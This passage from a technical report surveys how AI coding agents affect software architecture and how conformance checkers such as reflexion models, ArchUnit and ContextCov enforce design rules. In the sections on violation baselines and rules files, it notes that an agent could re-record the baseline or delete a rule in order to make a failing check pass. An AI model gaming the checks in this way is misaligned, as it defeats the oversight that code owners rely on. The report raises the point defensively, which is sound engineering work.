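The third method estimates the effect separately for the projects that adopted in each month, then averages the results. Many of those groups had fewer than 100 projects, and He and colleagues suggest that this left too little data to detect a real effect. That can't be the whole explanation, because the third method's 95 per cent intervals, judging by the published standard errors, end at about +14 per cent for warnings and +20 per cent for complexity, below the main estimates. The methods also differ in that the main one takes account of how each project changed after adoption, while the third uses only what it was like before. He and colleagues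 say they can't resolve the disagreement and urge caution about the quality results. The National Science Foundation funded the work, and two of the authors also had research awards from Google, which makes coding tools.

### Projects that let agents open pull requests

Cursor's users mostly work alongside the tool in an editor. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) applies the same method to agents that submit whole pull requests, such as Codex, Devin and Claude Code. Its data end in November 2025. It analyzes 401 projects with no trace of an earlier AI-based editor separately from 117 that had used one.

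| Change due to adoption | No earlier AI editor | Earlier AI editor |
|---|---|---|
| Commits per month | +36% | +3%, not significant |
| Lines added per month | +77% | −6%, not significant |
| Warnings | +18% | +19%, not significant |
| Cognitive complexity | +35% | +43% |

In the second group, complexity rose by 43 per cent although the agents did not detectably increase output, so more code can't easily explain the rise. However, complexity in these projects was already higher than expected two months before the first pull request from an agent. Agarwal and colleagues describe such early differences as concerning but not pervasive. Some of the increase may therefore have come from other things happening in those projects, including their existing use of AI editors.

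### Worse functions inside the same boundaries

The number of architectural smells in a system can stay steady while its complexity rises. Suppose the clinic's owners ask an agent for a waiting list, then for reminders, then for a discount on a second appointment. Each time, the agent adds branches to the booking function in `service`. The function grows from six branches to forty, and SonarQube's complexity score rises with it. The function still imports only `domain` and `data`, so the dependency graph doesn't change and Arcan reports no new smells.

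Larsen and Moghaddam suggest that agents may write more complex code within modules while respecting the boundaries between them, which could explain why their result differs from that of He and colleagues. They have not tested this explanation, but they cite an earlier finding that 33.8 per cent of static-analysis warnings never occur together with an architectural smell. The agents in SlopCodeBench also concentrated complexity in a few functions, although they had no existing boundaries to respect.

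The projects could explain the difference just as well, since Larsen and Moghaddam studied mature Java systems, while He and colleagues studied mostly young ones in TypeScript, Python and JavaScript. Running both tools on the same repositories before and after adoption would settle the question with fairly little work, but nobody has done this yet.

Agents sometimes create cyclic imports. *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (2026) compared patches by Claude Opus 4.6 with those by the older Sonnet 4, and patches by DeepSeek V3.2 with those by the older R1. Cyclic imports were among the most frequent problems that the analysis tool CodeQL reported. The newer model in each pair did not produce significantly fewer cyclic imports or other structural problems.

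### Projects that wrote instructions for their agents

Averages across all adopters hide large differences between teams. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) divided the projects that Agarwal and colleagues had studied by whether the repository contained any files with instructions or settings for AI tools in November 2025. Among projects with no earlier AI editor, complexity rose by 53 per cent in those without such files and by 27 per cent in those with them. Warnings rose by 24 and 14 per cent respectively. Duplicated code rose by about 15 per cent in both groups.

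Most of the context files were added too late to explain why the projects with them had half the damage. Only 3.8 per cent of those projects had added one before the month in which they adopted an agent. The median project with files also had 174 GitHub stars and 389 pull requests, compared with 55 and 87 for the others, so the files may simply be more common among teams that review their code more carefully. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues acknowledge this, add that these teams may have used better models, and present the result as a hypothesis.

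There are two further reasons for doubt. The gap in complexity is only about 1.3 times its standard error if the two estimates are treated as independent, so it could be due to chance. Also, complexity rose by 41 per cent in the Cursor study even though all 806 projects had a configuration file, which is how He and colleagues identified adopters.

Architectural rules in these files couldn't explain much of the gap either. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues recorded whether a file existed but not what it contained, and Ghimire and Damian found checkable dependency rules in only about 3 per cent of projects with context files. A team should write R1 down because agents often followed stated rules in the experiments that tested them, not because of this comparison.

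### Differences between agents

"Agent code" may also be too broad a category. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared 33,596 pull requests from five agents with 4,027 from people, all opened between December 2024 and July 2025 in projects with more than 100 stars. It also checked merged changes for signs that someone had undone them within 90 days.

| Author | Reverted within 90 days |
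|---|---|
| Codex | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 11.4% |
| People | 11.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 12.5% |
| Devin | 14.5% |

Only Codex and Devin differed significantly from people, and in opposite directions. The agents' code also differed in structure. Claude Code's was the most deeply nested, with a median of four levels compared with three for everyone else, but its pull requests were also far larger. No agent was best on all four structural measures.

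Kraishan's measure of reverts is crude. Kraishan looked for commits that mentioned a revert in their message and touched the file the pull request had changed most. In a busy file, such a commit may have undone someone else's work. People also choose which agent gets which task, so an agent's low revert rate can reflect easy tasks.

A second measure, from Kraishan, counts later commits to the same file per 100 changed lines. The median was 0.5 for Claude Code and 5.3 for people. But the median pull request changed 495 lines for Claude Code and 52 for people. At those sizes, three later commits would give a rate of 0.6 for Claude Code and 5.8 for people, so the size of the changes can account for almost the whole difference.

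Other comparisons of individual changes also find little difference between agents and people. Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, compared 2,275 merged pull requests from agents with the same number from people in popular Python projects. The agents' changes were about as likely to introduce bugs as the human ones, or less likely. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (November 2026) examined whether developers replace agents' code sooner than human code. For Devin, the number of analyses showing earlier replacement fell from 15 to 3 depending on which of three statistical methods was used, and comparisons within the same repository showed no difference.

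These results are consistent with the rise in complexity across whole projects, which can come from the larger number of changes. None of the three studies measured whether the changes followed a design.

### Private company code

Most software belongs to companies, where reviews may be stricter and projects older, but researchers rarely get to see it. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues had access to 441 private repositories from 27 companies, but studied how teams configure agents, not how agents affected the code. Two-thirds of the repositories had no instructions for AI tools that met the researchers' criteria. Of the configuration files that existed, 73.8 per cent never changed after being added, so any architectural rules in them would gradually go out of date.

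The figures on quality come from companies that sell tools for measuring or managing software development and that use their own data. Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) covers two years of records from 22,000 developers on the company's platform. Bugs per developer rose by 54 per cent, the median review took five times as long, and 31 per cent more pull requests merged without any review. Faros' *Frequently Asked Questions* reports a 242.7 per cent rise in production incidents per pull request.

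Part of the rise in bugs reflects more work, since developers also completed 34 per cent more tasks. If that figure is also per developer, bugs per task rose by only about 15 per cent (1.54 / 1.34 ≈ 1.15). The rise in unreviewed changes affects architecture more directly, because a reviewer is often the only safeguard for a rule like R3. But these are changes over time, not comparisons between adopters and similar teams without AI, so other causes could have contributed.

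GitClear, which sells code analytics, and GitKraken, which sells Git tools, examined 623 million code changes from 2023 to 2026. According to the trade publication LeadDev (2026), they found that duplication had risen by 81 per cent, reuse of existing code had fallen by 70 per cent, and refactoring of old code had fallen by 74 per cent. The drop in refactoring counts against the idea that agents make repair easy enough to outweigh the damage, because teams should then be refactoring more.

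The GitClear figures have the same weakness as those from Faros. Earlier GitClear reports compared periods before and after AI tools became common, and found rising churn, or code that developers soon rewrite. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) contrasts this finding with an academic study that found no significant change after projects adopted AI. Neither He and colleagues nor Agarwal and colleagues found a significant increase in duplication when they compared adopters with similar projects. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found an increase of about 15 per cent in nearly the same projects that Agarwal and colleagues had used. The controlled estimates differ somewhat, but all are far below 81 per cent.

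Comparing developers who use AI with those who don't can be misleading. In a January 2026 GitClear study, summarised in the company's *AI Research Background*, heavy AI users produced nine times as much churn (code that is soon rewritten) as non-users. They also produced four to ten times as much code that lasted, so the share of their code that was soon rewritten may have been no higher. GitClear attributes part of the difference in output to the kind of developer who uses AI most.

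## How conformance checkers compare code with a design

Arcan could not have detected a breach of R1 in the Java projects, because nobody had given it the intended design. A conformance checker takes that design as an input. It extracts the dependencies from the code, maps each one to a part of the design, and reports those that the design doesn't allow. The method dates from the 1990s and needs no language model, so the same code and rules always produce the same result.

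### Reflexion models

Murphy, Notkin and Sullivan (1995), in *Software Reflexion Models*, described the basic form of this comparison. An engineer supplies three things:

1. a high-level model, which is a diagram with a box for each part of the system and an arrow for each expected dependency;
2. a source model, which is a list of the dependencies that a tool has extracted from the code, such as function calls or imports;
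3. a map that assigns files to boxes.

A program replaces each file in the source model with its box, which turns thousands of dependencies between files into a few arrows between boxes. It then compares these arrows with the diagram. An arrow in both is a convergence, an arrow only in the code is a divergence, and an arrow only in the diagram is an absence. If *D* is the set of arrows in the design and *C* the set of arrows in the code, then:

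convergences = *D* ∩ *C*

divergences = *C* \ *D*

absences = *D* \ *C*

The diagram for the clinic's booking service has four arrows: web → service, service → domain, service → data and data → domain. The map needs only four lines, one for each folder. Suppose a tool finds five imports between packages:

| Import found in the code | Arrow | In the design? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| web/booking.py imports service/bookings.py | web → service | yes | convergence |
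| web/upcoming.py imports data/database.py | web → data | no | divergence, breaks R1 |
| service/bookings.py imports domain/fees.py | service → domain | yes | convergence |
| service/bookings.py imports data/database.py | service → data | yes | convergence |
| domain/fees.py imports data/settings.py | domain → data | no | divergence, breaks R2 |
| none | data → domain | yes | absence |

The agent's upcoming-appointments page breaches R1. A programmer could have caused the breach of R2 by moving the 24-hour cancellation limit into the database, so that the fee calculation has to read it from there. The absence means `data` no longer turns database rows into appointments, perhaps because someone wrote that code in `service` instead. This breaks neither rule, but the owners would probably want to know about it.

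The diagram is stricter than the rules because it prohibits every dependency it leaves out, not only those that a rule forbids. If service imported a function from web, for example, the program would report a divergence, although neither R1 nor R2 forbids that import.

Murphy and colleagues tested the method on NetBSD, a version of Unix with about 250,000 lines of code. A developer who knew other Unix systems drew the virtual-memory design he expected. His map had seven lines, because one pattern can cover many files. For example, `file=.*pager.*` assigns every file with "pager" in its name to the box called Pager. The tool compared his diagram with more than 15,000 calls and displayed the result in 20 seconds.

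One divergence ran from the file system to the pager. The developer looked at the calls behind it and concluded that the file system contained optimisations that rely on information from the pager. The divergence didn't necessarily mean anyone had made a mistake, since the diagram was only his guess about an unfamiliar system. In the 2001 journal version, also called *Software reflexion models*, Murphy, Notkin and Sullivan describe the aim as exploiting the drift between design and code, not removing it.

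The same comparison can check code against an existing design. Murphy and colleagues found a few modules in a program-restructuring tool that did not follow its layers. An industrial partner compared a 6,000-line subsystem with its design documents and found no differences. At Microsoft, an engineer used the method for four weeks to plan a reorganisation of Excel, which had over a million lines of code, and wrote a map of almost 1,000 entries.

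The map is a weak point when a team uses the method to enforce rules, because a program can't compare files that the map leaves out. Murphy's *The Software Reflexion Model Technique* (University of British Columbia) explains the steps with the compiler gcc. The engineer's tool extracted about 8,000 calls, and the finished model summarises 3,704 of them. Leaving code out helps an engineer who is studying one part of a system. But if an agent working on the booking service created a new folder called helpers, a four-line map wouldn't cover it. A page in web could then import a helper that imports the database code, and neither import would appear in the result. A team can close this gap with a second check that fails if any file isn't mapped to a box.

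### The same system as a matrix

Diagrams become unreadable when a system has dozens of parts. Sangal, Jordan and colleagues (2005), in *Using Dependency Models to Manage Complex Software Architecture*, used a table instead. Manufacturers had long planned product development with such tables, known as dependency structure matrices. The rows and columns list the same parts in the same order, and an X means that the part at the top of the column depends on the part at the start of the row. This is the matrix for the five imports above:

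| | web | service | data | domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **web** | · | | | |
| **service** | X | · | | |
| **data** | X | X | · | X |
| **domain** | | X | | · |

The dots mark the diagonal. Because the matrix lists higher layers first, a dependency on a lower layer falls below the diagonal and a dependency on a higher layer falls above it. Four of the five crosses are below the diagonal. The one above it, in the domain column, is the breach of R2. In a large matrix, such a cross is easy to see because the area above the diagonal should be empty.

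The breach of R1 doesn't stand out. The cross for web → data is below the diagonal, next to the permitted ones, because web really is above data. Sangal and colleagues distinguish layered systems, in which a part may use anything beneath it, from strictly layered systems, in which it may use only the next layer down. R1 is a strict rule, so the owners have to state it. In the notation of Lattix, the company that makes the tool, they could write:

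```
web cannot-use data, domain
domain cannot-use web, service, data
```

The tool then marks every cell that contains a forbidden dependency, on either side of the diagonal. A rule for a package also covers everything inside it, and a team can add an exception by writing an overriding rule.

The order of the rows matters too. The tool's partitioning algorithm reorders the parts to move dependencies below the diagonal, and groups parts that form a cycle. This helps people find the layers in an undocumented system. For the booking service, however, the algorithm could swap data and domain, which would put all five crosses below the diagonal and hide the breach of R2, even though the code hadn't changed. The position of a cross is therefore evidence of a breach only if the owners have fixed the order themselves.

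Sangal and colleagues tried the approach on Haystack, a 196,707-line Java research program for managing personal information. Its original designer had left, and no architecture diagram existed. A graduate student reorganised the matrix until it reflected a plausible design, then examined four regions that should have been empty. In one, the basic data model depended on parts built on top of it, mainly because developers had put helper functions wherever they were easy to find. Another should have been empty because the user interface (`ozone`) and the server were supposed to be independent. This needed its own rule, `ozone cannot-use server`.

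The case study shows that the matrix can help someone recover a design and list where the code violates it. Sangal and colleagues had not yet tested whether the rules kept later changes consistent with the design. Two of the four authors worked for Lattix.

### Rules as tests

A team can also write each rule as a test and run it with the tests of the program's behaviour. ArchUnit is a free library that does this for Java. If the clinic's system were in Java, R1 could look like this:

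```java
@ArchTest
static final ArchRule r1 = noClasses()
    .that().resideInAPackage("com.clinic.web..")
    .should().dependOnClassesThat()
    .resideInAnyPackage("com.clinic.data..", "com.clinic.domain..")
    .because("pages get appointments through service (R1)");
```

ArchUnit reads the compiled program, builds a graph of its classes (the units into which Java code is divided) and looks for any dependency from a class in web to one in data or domain. If it finds one, the test fails with an error message that lists the classes involved. OpenAI's linters also put repair instructions in their error messages, and the clinic could do the same in the `because` line.

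Small differences in wording change what the test covers. Two dots stand for any number of packages, so the shorter pattern `..data..` would also match outside libraries with a package called data, such as Spring's `org.springframework.data`. ArchUnit also distinguishes accessing a class from depending on it. An access is a call to a method or constructor, or the use of a field. A rule about dependence covers accesses, and it also catches a class in web that only mentions a data class as the type of an input, which a rule about access would miss.

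The test must also be limited to direct dependencies. In the intended design, every page reaches the database through service, so a checker that followed chains of imports would fail every page.

ArchUnit can check a whole design at once. Developers can use one function to define layers and the dependencies allowed between them, and another to report cycles between packages. The cycle check would catch data's import of the date-formatting function from service, even though none of the clinic's rules forbids it. ArchUnit can also read a component diagram written in PlantUML, a text notation for diagrams, and report every dependency in the code that is missing from the diagram. This resembles a reflexion model, but it reports only divergences, not absences.

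Other languages have similar tools. VirtusLab, a software company, lists import-linter for Python, eslint-plugin-boundaries for JavaScript and TypeScript, NetArchTest and ArchUnitNET for .NET, and go-cleanarch for Go. The clinic's actual system is in Python, so its owners would probably start with import-linter, which checks imports against declared contracts.

VirtusLab also reports a small experiment with a coding agent. The agent had to create an order feature with a controller, which handles requests, a service layer and a repository, which reads and writes the database. It did so ten times under each of three conditions:

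| | Agent alone | Agent that can revise its work | The same, with ArchUnit tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller used the repository directly | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Code contained cyclic dependencies | 4 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Code passed every architecture rule | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

R1 forbids the shortcut in the first row. The zeros in the last column are partly a result of the experiment's setup, because the agent could not finish while an architecture test was failing, and the experiment judged the code by those same rules. The agent finished all ten times, which is more informative. VirtusLab doesn't name the model or say whether the agent also received the rules as text, so the experiment doesn't show how a context file would have compared.

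### Starting with code that already breaks the rule

Old systems usually violate a new rule the first time a team checks it. *Introducing an Architectural Conformance Process in Continuous Integration* (Pinto, Terra and colleagues, 2017) cites researchers who found almost 5,000 violations in software for portable measuring devices after three years without a checker. Another group found more than 2,200 in a personnel system, and the team never fixed most of them. Researchers estimated that restoring the original architecture of a large banking application would take 2,100 person-days.

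No team can stop work until it has removed thousands of violations, but a test that always fails is no use either. A violation baseline solves this by recording the existing violations and failing only on new ones. In ArchUnit, the team wraps the rule in one more function:

```java
static final ArchRule r1Frozen = FreezingArchRule.freeze(r1);
```

On the first run, ArchUnit writes every violation to a text file, which the team can keep with its code. On later runs it ignores the violations in the file and reports any others. When somebody fixes an old violation, ArchUnit deletes it from the file and will report it if it comes back. The number of permitted violations can therefore fall but not rise. For the Go project with 107 forbidden imports of `encoding/json`, a tool that worked this way would accept those 107 and reject any new ones.

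ArchUnit has to recognise an old violation after people edit the code around it. By default it ignores line numbers but requires all other details to match. Adding a comment above an old database query therefore doesn't make the test fail, but renaming the function that contains the query can make the violation look new. When a programmer tidies old code, a test may then fail because of a problem that was already there.

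An easy way to make a failing check pass is to record the baseline again. ArchUnit's `freeze.refreeze=true` setting does this by storing all current violations and reporting success. The setting has legitimate uses, such as updating the baseline when the message format changes, but an agent told to make the tests pass could use it to permit its own violation. ArchUnit doesn't create new baseline files unless a team allows it, and the team can also forbid baseline updates on the server that checks changes. Since the baseline is a text file, a new entry also appears in the diff, where a reviewer can reject it.

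### What the checkers miss

A passing check means only that the tool found no forbidden dependency. *The accuracy of dependency analysis in static architecture compliance checking* (2017) measured what share of dependencies such tools detect by running ten of them on Java code with 34 kinds of dependency. On average, the tools reported 77 per cent of the dependencies in that code and 72 per cent of those within one module of FreeMind, an open-source mind-mapping program. Results differed widely between tools, and ten kinds of dependency were hard to detect.

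A checker that misses 23 per cent of dependencies can miss a much smaller share of broken rules. A page that queries the database usually depends on data in several ways, and the tool has to detect only one of them. If a page had three such dependencies and the tool missed each with a probability of 23 per cent, independently of the others, it would miss all three about 1 per cent of the time (0.23³ ≈ 0.012). But the misses are not independent, because a tool that can't detect a certain kind of dependency misses it every time. The versions tested are also at least nine years old, and some of the tools have probably improved since then.

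A checker that reads compiled Java code can't detect some dependencies on constants, because the compiler copies the value of a fixed constant into the code that uses it. If a page in web used a constant from domain for the 24-hour limit, the compiled page would contain the number 24 and no reference to domain. A checker that reads source code can detect that dependency.

Dependency injection causes a more serious gap. In this common technique, a part of the program receives the objects it needs from outside instead of importing them. An agent could write the upcoming-appointments page like this:

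```python
# web/upcoming.py
def upcoming_page(request, store):
    rows = store.query(
        "SELECT starts_at FROM appointments "
        "WHERE client_id = ? AND starts_at > ?",
        request.client_id, request.time)
    return render("upcoming.html", rows)
```

The code that starts the program passes the database in as `store`. The page still bypasses service and shows clients their cancelled appointments, but it imports nothing from data, so a check of R1 passes. One of the agents in Canedo's experiment broke a rule in this way. A checker is more likely to catch this in Java, because a function normally has to declare the type of each input, and naming the database class there creates a dependency that the checker can find.

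A team can't simply forbid dependency injection, because the same technique, used for a different purpose, is also the usual way to keep R2. If the fee calculation needs the cancellation limit from the database, the domain package can declare the limit as a dependency and another package can supply it.

Dynamic loading has a similar effect. A program can choose a module while it is running, for example by reading the module's name from a settings file:

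```python
store = importlib.import_module(settings.STORE_MODULE)
```

This line does not contain the name "data", so a tool that reads import statements finds nothing. Sangal and colleagues had a related problem with Haystack, where they sometimes wanted to know which class a part used at run time rather than the class named in its code.

In *Real-Time Reflexion Modelling in Architecture Reconciliation*, Buckley, Ali and colleagues (2015) watched five experienced developers, four of them architects, check systems at financial companies with a conformance checker. Three of the five wanted the tool to cover more than the code it could read. One described a web service that started a process in an outside component, which later sent events back to another part of the system. He knew the relationship existed but could not see how the tool would find it.

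Recording a program's behavior as it runs can reveal some of these links, but the recording covers only what happened during that run. If no test opens the upcoming-appointments page, the recording will not include that page's query.

Other rules don't concern dependencies. Ghimire and Damian cite a study by Schröder and Buchgeher (2019) in which the architects of three industrial projects described kinds of rules that common conformance tools don't cover. The clinic's R3 is another such rule.

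Ghimire and Damian mention an approach by Maffort and colleagues for teams that have not stated their rules. It uses simple heuristics to find likely violations in a project's history. If nearly every page in web has always gone through service, a page that doesn't is suspicious. On three systems, between 54 and 63 per cent of the reported violations were real. That may be good enough for a list that an architect reads once, but it is too low for a check that blocks changes, because about two in five reports would be wrong.

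### What teams do with the violations

Finding a violation is useful only if somebody acts on it. Buckley and colleagues found that fewer than half of the detected violations were gone after four months. They studied five systems from four companies, ranging from 38,000 to 2.2 million lines of Java. Each participant drew the intended design in JITTAC, a reflexion-model tool, assigned code to the boxes in that design, and examined the violations as they appeared. Sessions lasted one to two hours, and the researchers interviewed the participants again four to seven months later.

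Most of those who removed violations changed the model rather than the code. This can be reasonable, because someone who draws a design from memory may forget a dependency that everyone accepts, and the model should then include it. But changing the model can also hide a real violation in seconds, while changing the code of a ten-year-old banking system can take weeks.

In an earlier study at IBM, which Buckley and colleagues describe, researchers reported violations to a team every four or five months for two years, and the team removed none of them in response.

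Pinto and colleagues built a tool called ArchCI and connected it to a project's continuous integration, the automatic process that builds and tests each change before it joins the shared code. When a developer submits code, ArchCI checks the changed classes against the project's constraints. It merges the code if it finds no violation and otherwise rejects it.

In the project, three developers were moving a system for controlling remote cameras to a new codebase. Over six releases between August and October 2015, they introduced 44 constraints in small batches, starting with the main layers.

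| Release | Constraints in force | Violations found | Violations after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| r0 | 8 | 9 | 0 |
| r1 | 15 | 5 | 0 |
| r2 | 19 | 6 | 0 |
| r3 | 23 | 13 | 0 |
| r4 | 28 | 9 | 0 |
| r5 | 42 | 0 | – |

All 42 violations were gone before the next release, and the dates show that each batch disappeared within a day. Twenty of them broke the same constraint, which allowed only the data-access classes to use a certain database library. The service classes used it directly in three releases because the developers kept carrying old code over into the new system, and the check caught the violations each time.

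The only correction Pinto and colleagues record for r2 is the removal of a constraint, but the six violations listed for that release broke three other constraints, so it is unclear how the developers dealt with them.

Rules are also easy to get wrong. The removed constraint allowed service classes to depend only on controllers, which produced so many violations that the developer dropped it. Pinto and colleagues later pointed out that it should also have allowed Java's standard library, which almost every class uses.

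### Why the results differ

The most obvious difference is that nothing happened when someone ignored a violation at the financial companies, whereas ArchCI rejected the code. ArchCI also reported violations sooner. A developer whose change has just failed still remembers the code and can often fix it in minutes, while an architect who sees a violation years later has to find out who wrote it, why, and what now relies on it.

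But the two studies also differ in ways that have nothing to do with the tools:

| | Buckley and colleagues | Pinto and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | five | one |
| Lines of code | 38,000 to 2.2 million | 8,490 to 13,732 |
| Age | about 1 to more than 10 years | new codebase |
| When the check ran | in one session | whenever a developer submitted code |
| Violations removed | fewer than half after 4 to 7 months | all before the next release |

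In the camera project, the same experienced developer wrote the constraints and corrected the violations, with some guidance from the researchers. That developer knew what each rule was for and had agreed to take part. Neither study had a comparison group, so we can't tell from the 42 quick repairs how much blocking would achieve in a large, old system where architects write the rules and other people write the code.

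Blocking may not be essential. Buckley and colleagues describe a company that made conformance checks a standard part of its work, with a formal process for removing violations. The number of violations fell over the life of its products. The company built a family of related products from shared code, so it had more reason than most to keep the structure intact. In that case and in the camera project, someone was responsible for removing violations, whereas after the one-off sessions and the reports at IBM, that work fell to people who had other work to do.

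A team can weaken even a blocking check. ArchCI lets developers mark a constraint as technical debt, after which the tool only warns about violations. The mark applies to the whole constraint, so the tool stops blocking new violations as well as old ones. A baseline is better for a rule that the team still wants new code to follow.

The rules file also needs protection. If a code change also alters the constraints, ArchCI checks the whole project against the new constraints. A developer or an agent could therefore submit a forbidden import and delete the rule against it in the same change, and the check would pass. Rules sometimes need to change, as the faulty constraint in the camera project did, but a team that relies on a checker to control its agents should require a person to approve any change to the rules or the baseline.

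## Turning a sentence of design intent into a check

A conformance checker needs rules that a program can run, but owners write their design intent in sentences, so someone has to translate those sentences into rules. Language models can now do this translation or judge the code against the sentences directly, but both methods produce errors.

*Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) calls a constraint that no tool can enforce "a wish rather than a constraint". In one of its examples, a refund feature must not modify the ledger module. A server can enforce that by checking which files a change touches. Many written rules don't meet this standard. Ghimire and Damian found sentences that stated dependency rules but could check only about half of them, and R3 isn't even a dependency rule. But R3 protects what the clinic's clients pay, so its owners have good reason to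 get as close to a check as they can.

### From a context file to a set of checks

Sharma (2026), in *ContextCov*, describes a program that turns a whole context file into checks and runs them while an agent works. It has four stages:

1. *Extraction.* The program splits the file into instructions and keeps the headings above each one. "Use pytest" under the headings "Backend" and "Testing" applies only to tests of the backend, the part of the software that runs on the server. GPT-5.2 rewrites each instruction as a sentence that makes sense on its own.
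2. *Sorting.* The model assigns each sentence to one of four groups: commands the agent may run, the way it writes code, deterministic architectural rules and semantic architectural rules.
3. *Generation.* Claude Code with Opus 4.5 writes a short Python check for each rule in the first three groups, tries it on samples and revises it. For a semantic rule, it writes instructions for an LLM judge instead.
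4. *Enforcement.* ContextCov blocks forbidden commands before they run, searches the code for forbidden patterns, and builds a dependency graph from the imports. The agent receives the broken rule and the place where it broke it, often with a suggested repair. Semantic rules only produce warnings.

Developers can read and edit the checks before they take effect. When someone changes one part of the context file, ContextCov regenerates only the checks for that part.

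Sharma illustrates this with the context file of VS Code, Microsoft's code editor. The file describes layers from `base`, which holds general utilities, up to `workbench`, the main application, and lists four folders inside `workbench`: `browser`, `services`, `contrib` and `api`. Suppose an agent has to add a function that tidies up file paths, and puts it in `workbench/common`, because the code that needs it is there, or directly in `workbench`. The function belongs in `base`, where every layer can use it. The generated check reports any file in `workbench` outside the four listed folders and suggests moving it to one of them or to `base`.

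The example also shows how a translation can go wrong. VS Code's file describes the four folders but doesn't forbid others, so the check adds a prohibition that isn't in the file. The check would also report the code that needed the function, since that code is in `workbench/common`. And an agent could pass the check by putting the function in `workbench/services`, which is still the wrong layer.

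A semantic rule in the same file forbids one component from changing another through the other's storage keys, the names under which it saves its settings. The dependency graph doesn't show which component a key belongs to, so ContextCov gives the code change to an LLM judge, which might warn that the settings code reads the terminal's font size.

### What the ContextCov experiment measured

Sharma tested ContextCov on SWE-bench Lite, a selection of 300 tasks from 12 Python projects. A language model wrote a context file for each project from its contribution guides and tool settings. ContextCov turned these files into 788 checks, including 158 deterministic architectural rules and 93 semantic ones.

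The checks reported 5,435 violations in the projects' existing code. People inspected a random sample of 384 and judged 82.8 per cent genuine, so about one report in six was a false alarm. Sharma does not report how many violations the checks missed.

GPT-5.2 then attempted every task in three ways: with only the context file, with the file and feedback from Claude Opus 4.5 as a critic, and with the file and feedback from ContextCov. Feedback was limited to five rounds.

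| | Context file only | With critic | With ContextCov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final changes without violations | 67.0% | 50.3% | 88.3% |
| Issues resolved | 53.0% | 52.3% | 57.3% |
| Average time spent producing feedback | – | 134 s | 28 s |

The 88.3 per cent figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same checks gave the agent feedback and scored its final changes. When the critic judged those changes, it found no violations in 30.1 per cent of those made with ContextCov and 29.2 per cent of those made with the context file alone. The critic may have flagged problems that no check covers, but its judgments show no benefit from ContextCov.

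The 50.3 per cent figure is doubtful for another reason. The paper reports 151 clean changes and an average of 1.01 violations for the critic group both when the checks did the scoring and when the critic did. One set of numbers may have been copied into the wrong place.

The projects' own tests decided which issues counted as resolved, so that gain is more trustworthy. With ContextCov, the agent resolved 13 more of the 300 issues than with the context file alone, a small difference but probably not due to chance (*p* = 0.031). No architectural violations remained in the changes made with ContextCov. Sharma doesn't say how many the agent made without it, so there may have been few to prevent.

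### The same design as text and as checks

*CodeSpec* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared checks with text more directly. In its method, the agent plans a feature before writing any code. It splits the request into separate requirements and, for each one, lists the functions or classes involved, in order, with evidence from the existing code for every link. For the clinic's upcoming-appointments page, the chain would run from the handler in web to the listing function in service, then to a query in data.

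The model then turns each chain into two sets of checks. Architecture checks test whether each part exists and connects to the next as planned, and whether the required data passes between them. Behaviour checks test the results, including those for unusual inputs and any changes to stored data. The agent keeps revising its code until every check passes or it runs out of steps.

Wang and colleagues tested this with DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 30 tasks from FeatureBench, a benchmark that asks for whole features in existing projects. A second version of the method gave the agent the same kind of plan, but as text. The two versions did about equally well when the instructions were shorter than 3,000 words. On tasks with 3,000 to 5,000 words of instructions, the version with checks passed 71.8 per cent of the feature tests and the text version 43.8 per cent. In runs of more than 200 turns, the version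 with checks passed 65.2 per cent, 14 points more than the text version.

These scores measure whether the feature works, not whether the code obeys a design rule. The long-instruction group is only part of a 30-task set, so a few tasks could account for much of the gap. Over all 30 tasks, the score fell from 70.7 to 66.6 per cent when the researchers removed the architecture checks. Both scores have standard deviations of more than five points, so the drop could easily be chance.

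CodeSpec's checks also differ from architectural invariants. They specify what must exist but not what the agent must avoid, so a page that calls service and also queries the database would pass. And the agent designs each feature itself, whereas R1 to R3 come from the owners and apply to every change. The results suggest that checks help an agent follow a complicated plan through a long task, but they are weaker evidence on whether checks protect a rule for years.

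### How often a generated check is wrong

Lucena, Alves and Brunet (2025) studied the translation step by itself in *Language Models as Architectural Gatekeepers*. They hope eventually to derive tests from developers' remarks in pull requests, the material that DesignHunter collects. For this first experiment, GPT-4o generated 30 rules in the style of such remarks about six small Java programs, each demonstrating a common design pattern. Codestral, a coding model from Mistral AI, then wrote one test per rule.

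Of the 30 tests, 29 compiled, 19 passed, and 23 checked what the rule meant. The 11 failures came from mistakes in the tests, not in the programs. Lucena and colleagues found 15 flawed tests in total, nine of which could be fixed by changing at most four lines.

Two tests passed while checking something unrelated to their rule. This is more dangerous than a failing test because a team that relied on them would think the rule was protected. The experiment also ran the tests only on the sample programs, not on versions that broke the rules, so it doesn't show how many violations the other tests would catch.

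*SpecGuardBench* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of error with newer models. It gave agents 291 one-sentence specifications from 13 Python projects, along with the code each sentence describes. The agents wrote checks and the situations in which to run them. The benchmark then applied the checks to correct code, to code that broke the specification, and to code that still satisfied it but differed in other ways.

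| Agent program and model | Violations caught (%) | False alarms (%) | Right on all versions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.8 | 23.0 | 61.9 |
| Claude Code, Opus 5 | 65.3 | 20.6 | 50.2 |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 66.7 | 26.8 | 45.0 |
| OpenCode, GLM-5.3 | 74.2 | 15.1 | 62.9 |

Most of these specifications concern behaviour, such as what a function must return. A ban on an import is easier to check, so agents would probably do better with R1.

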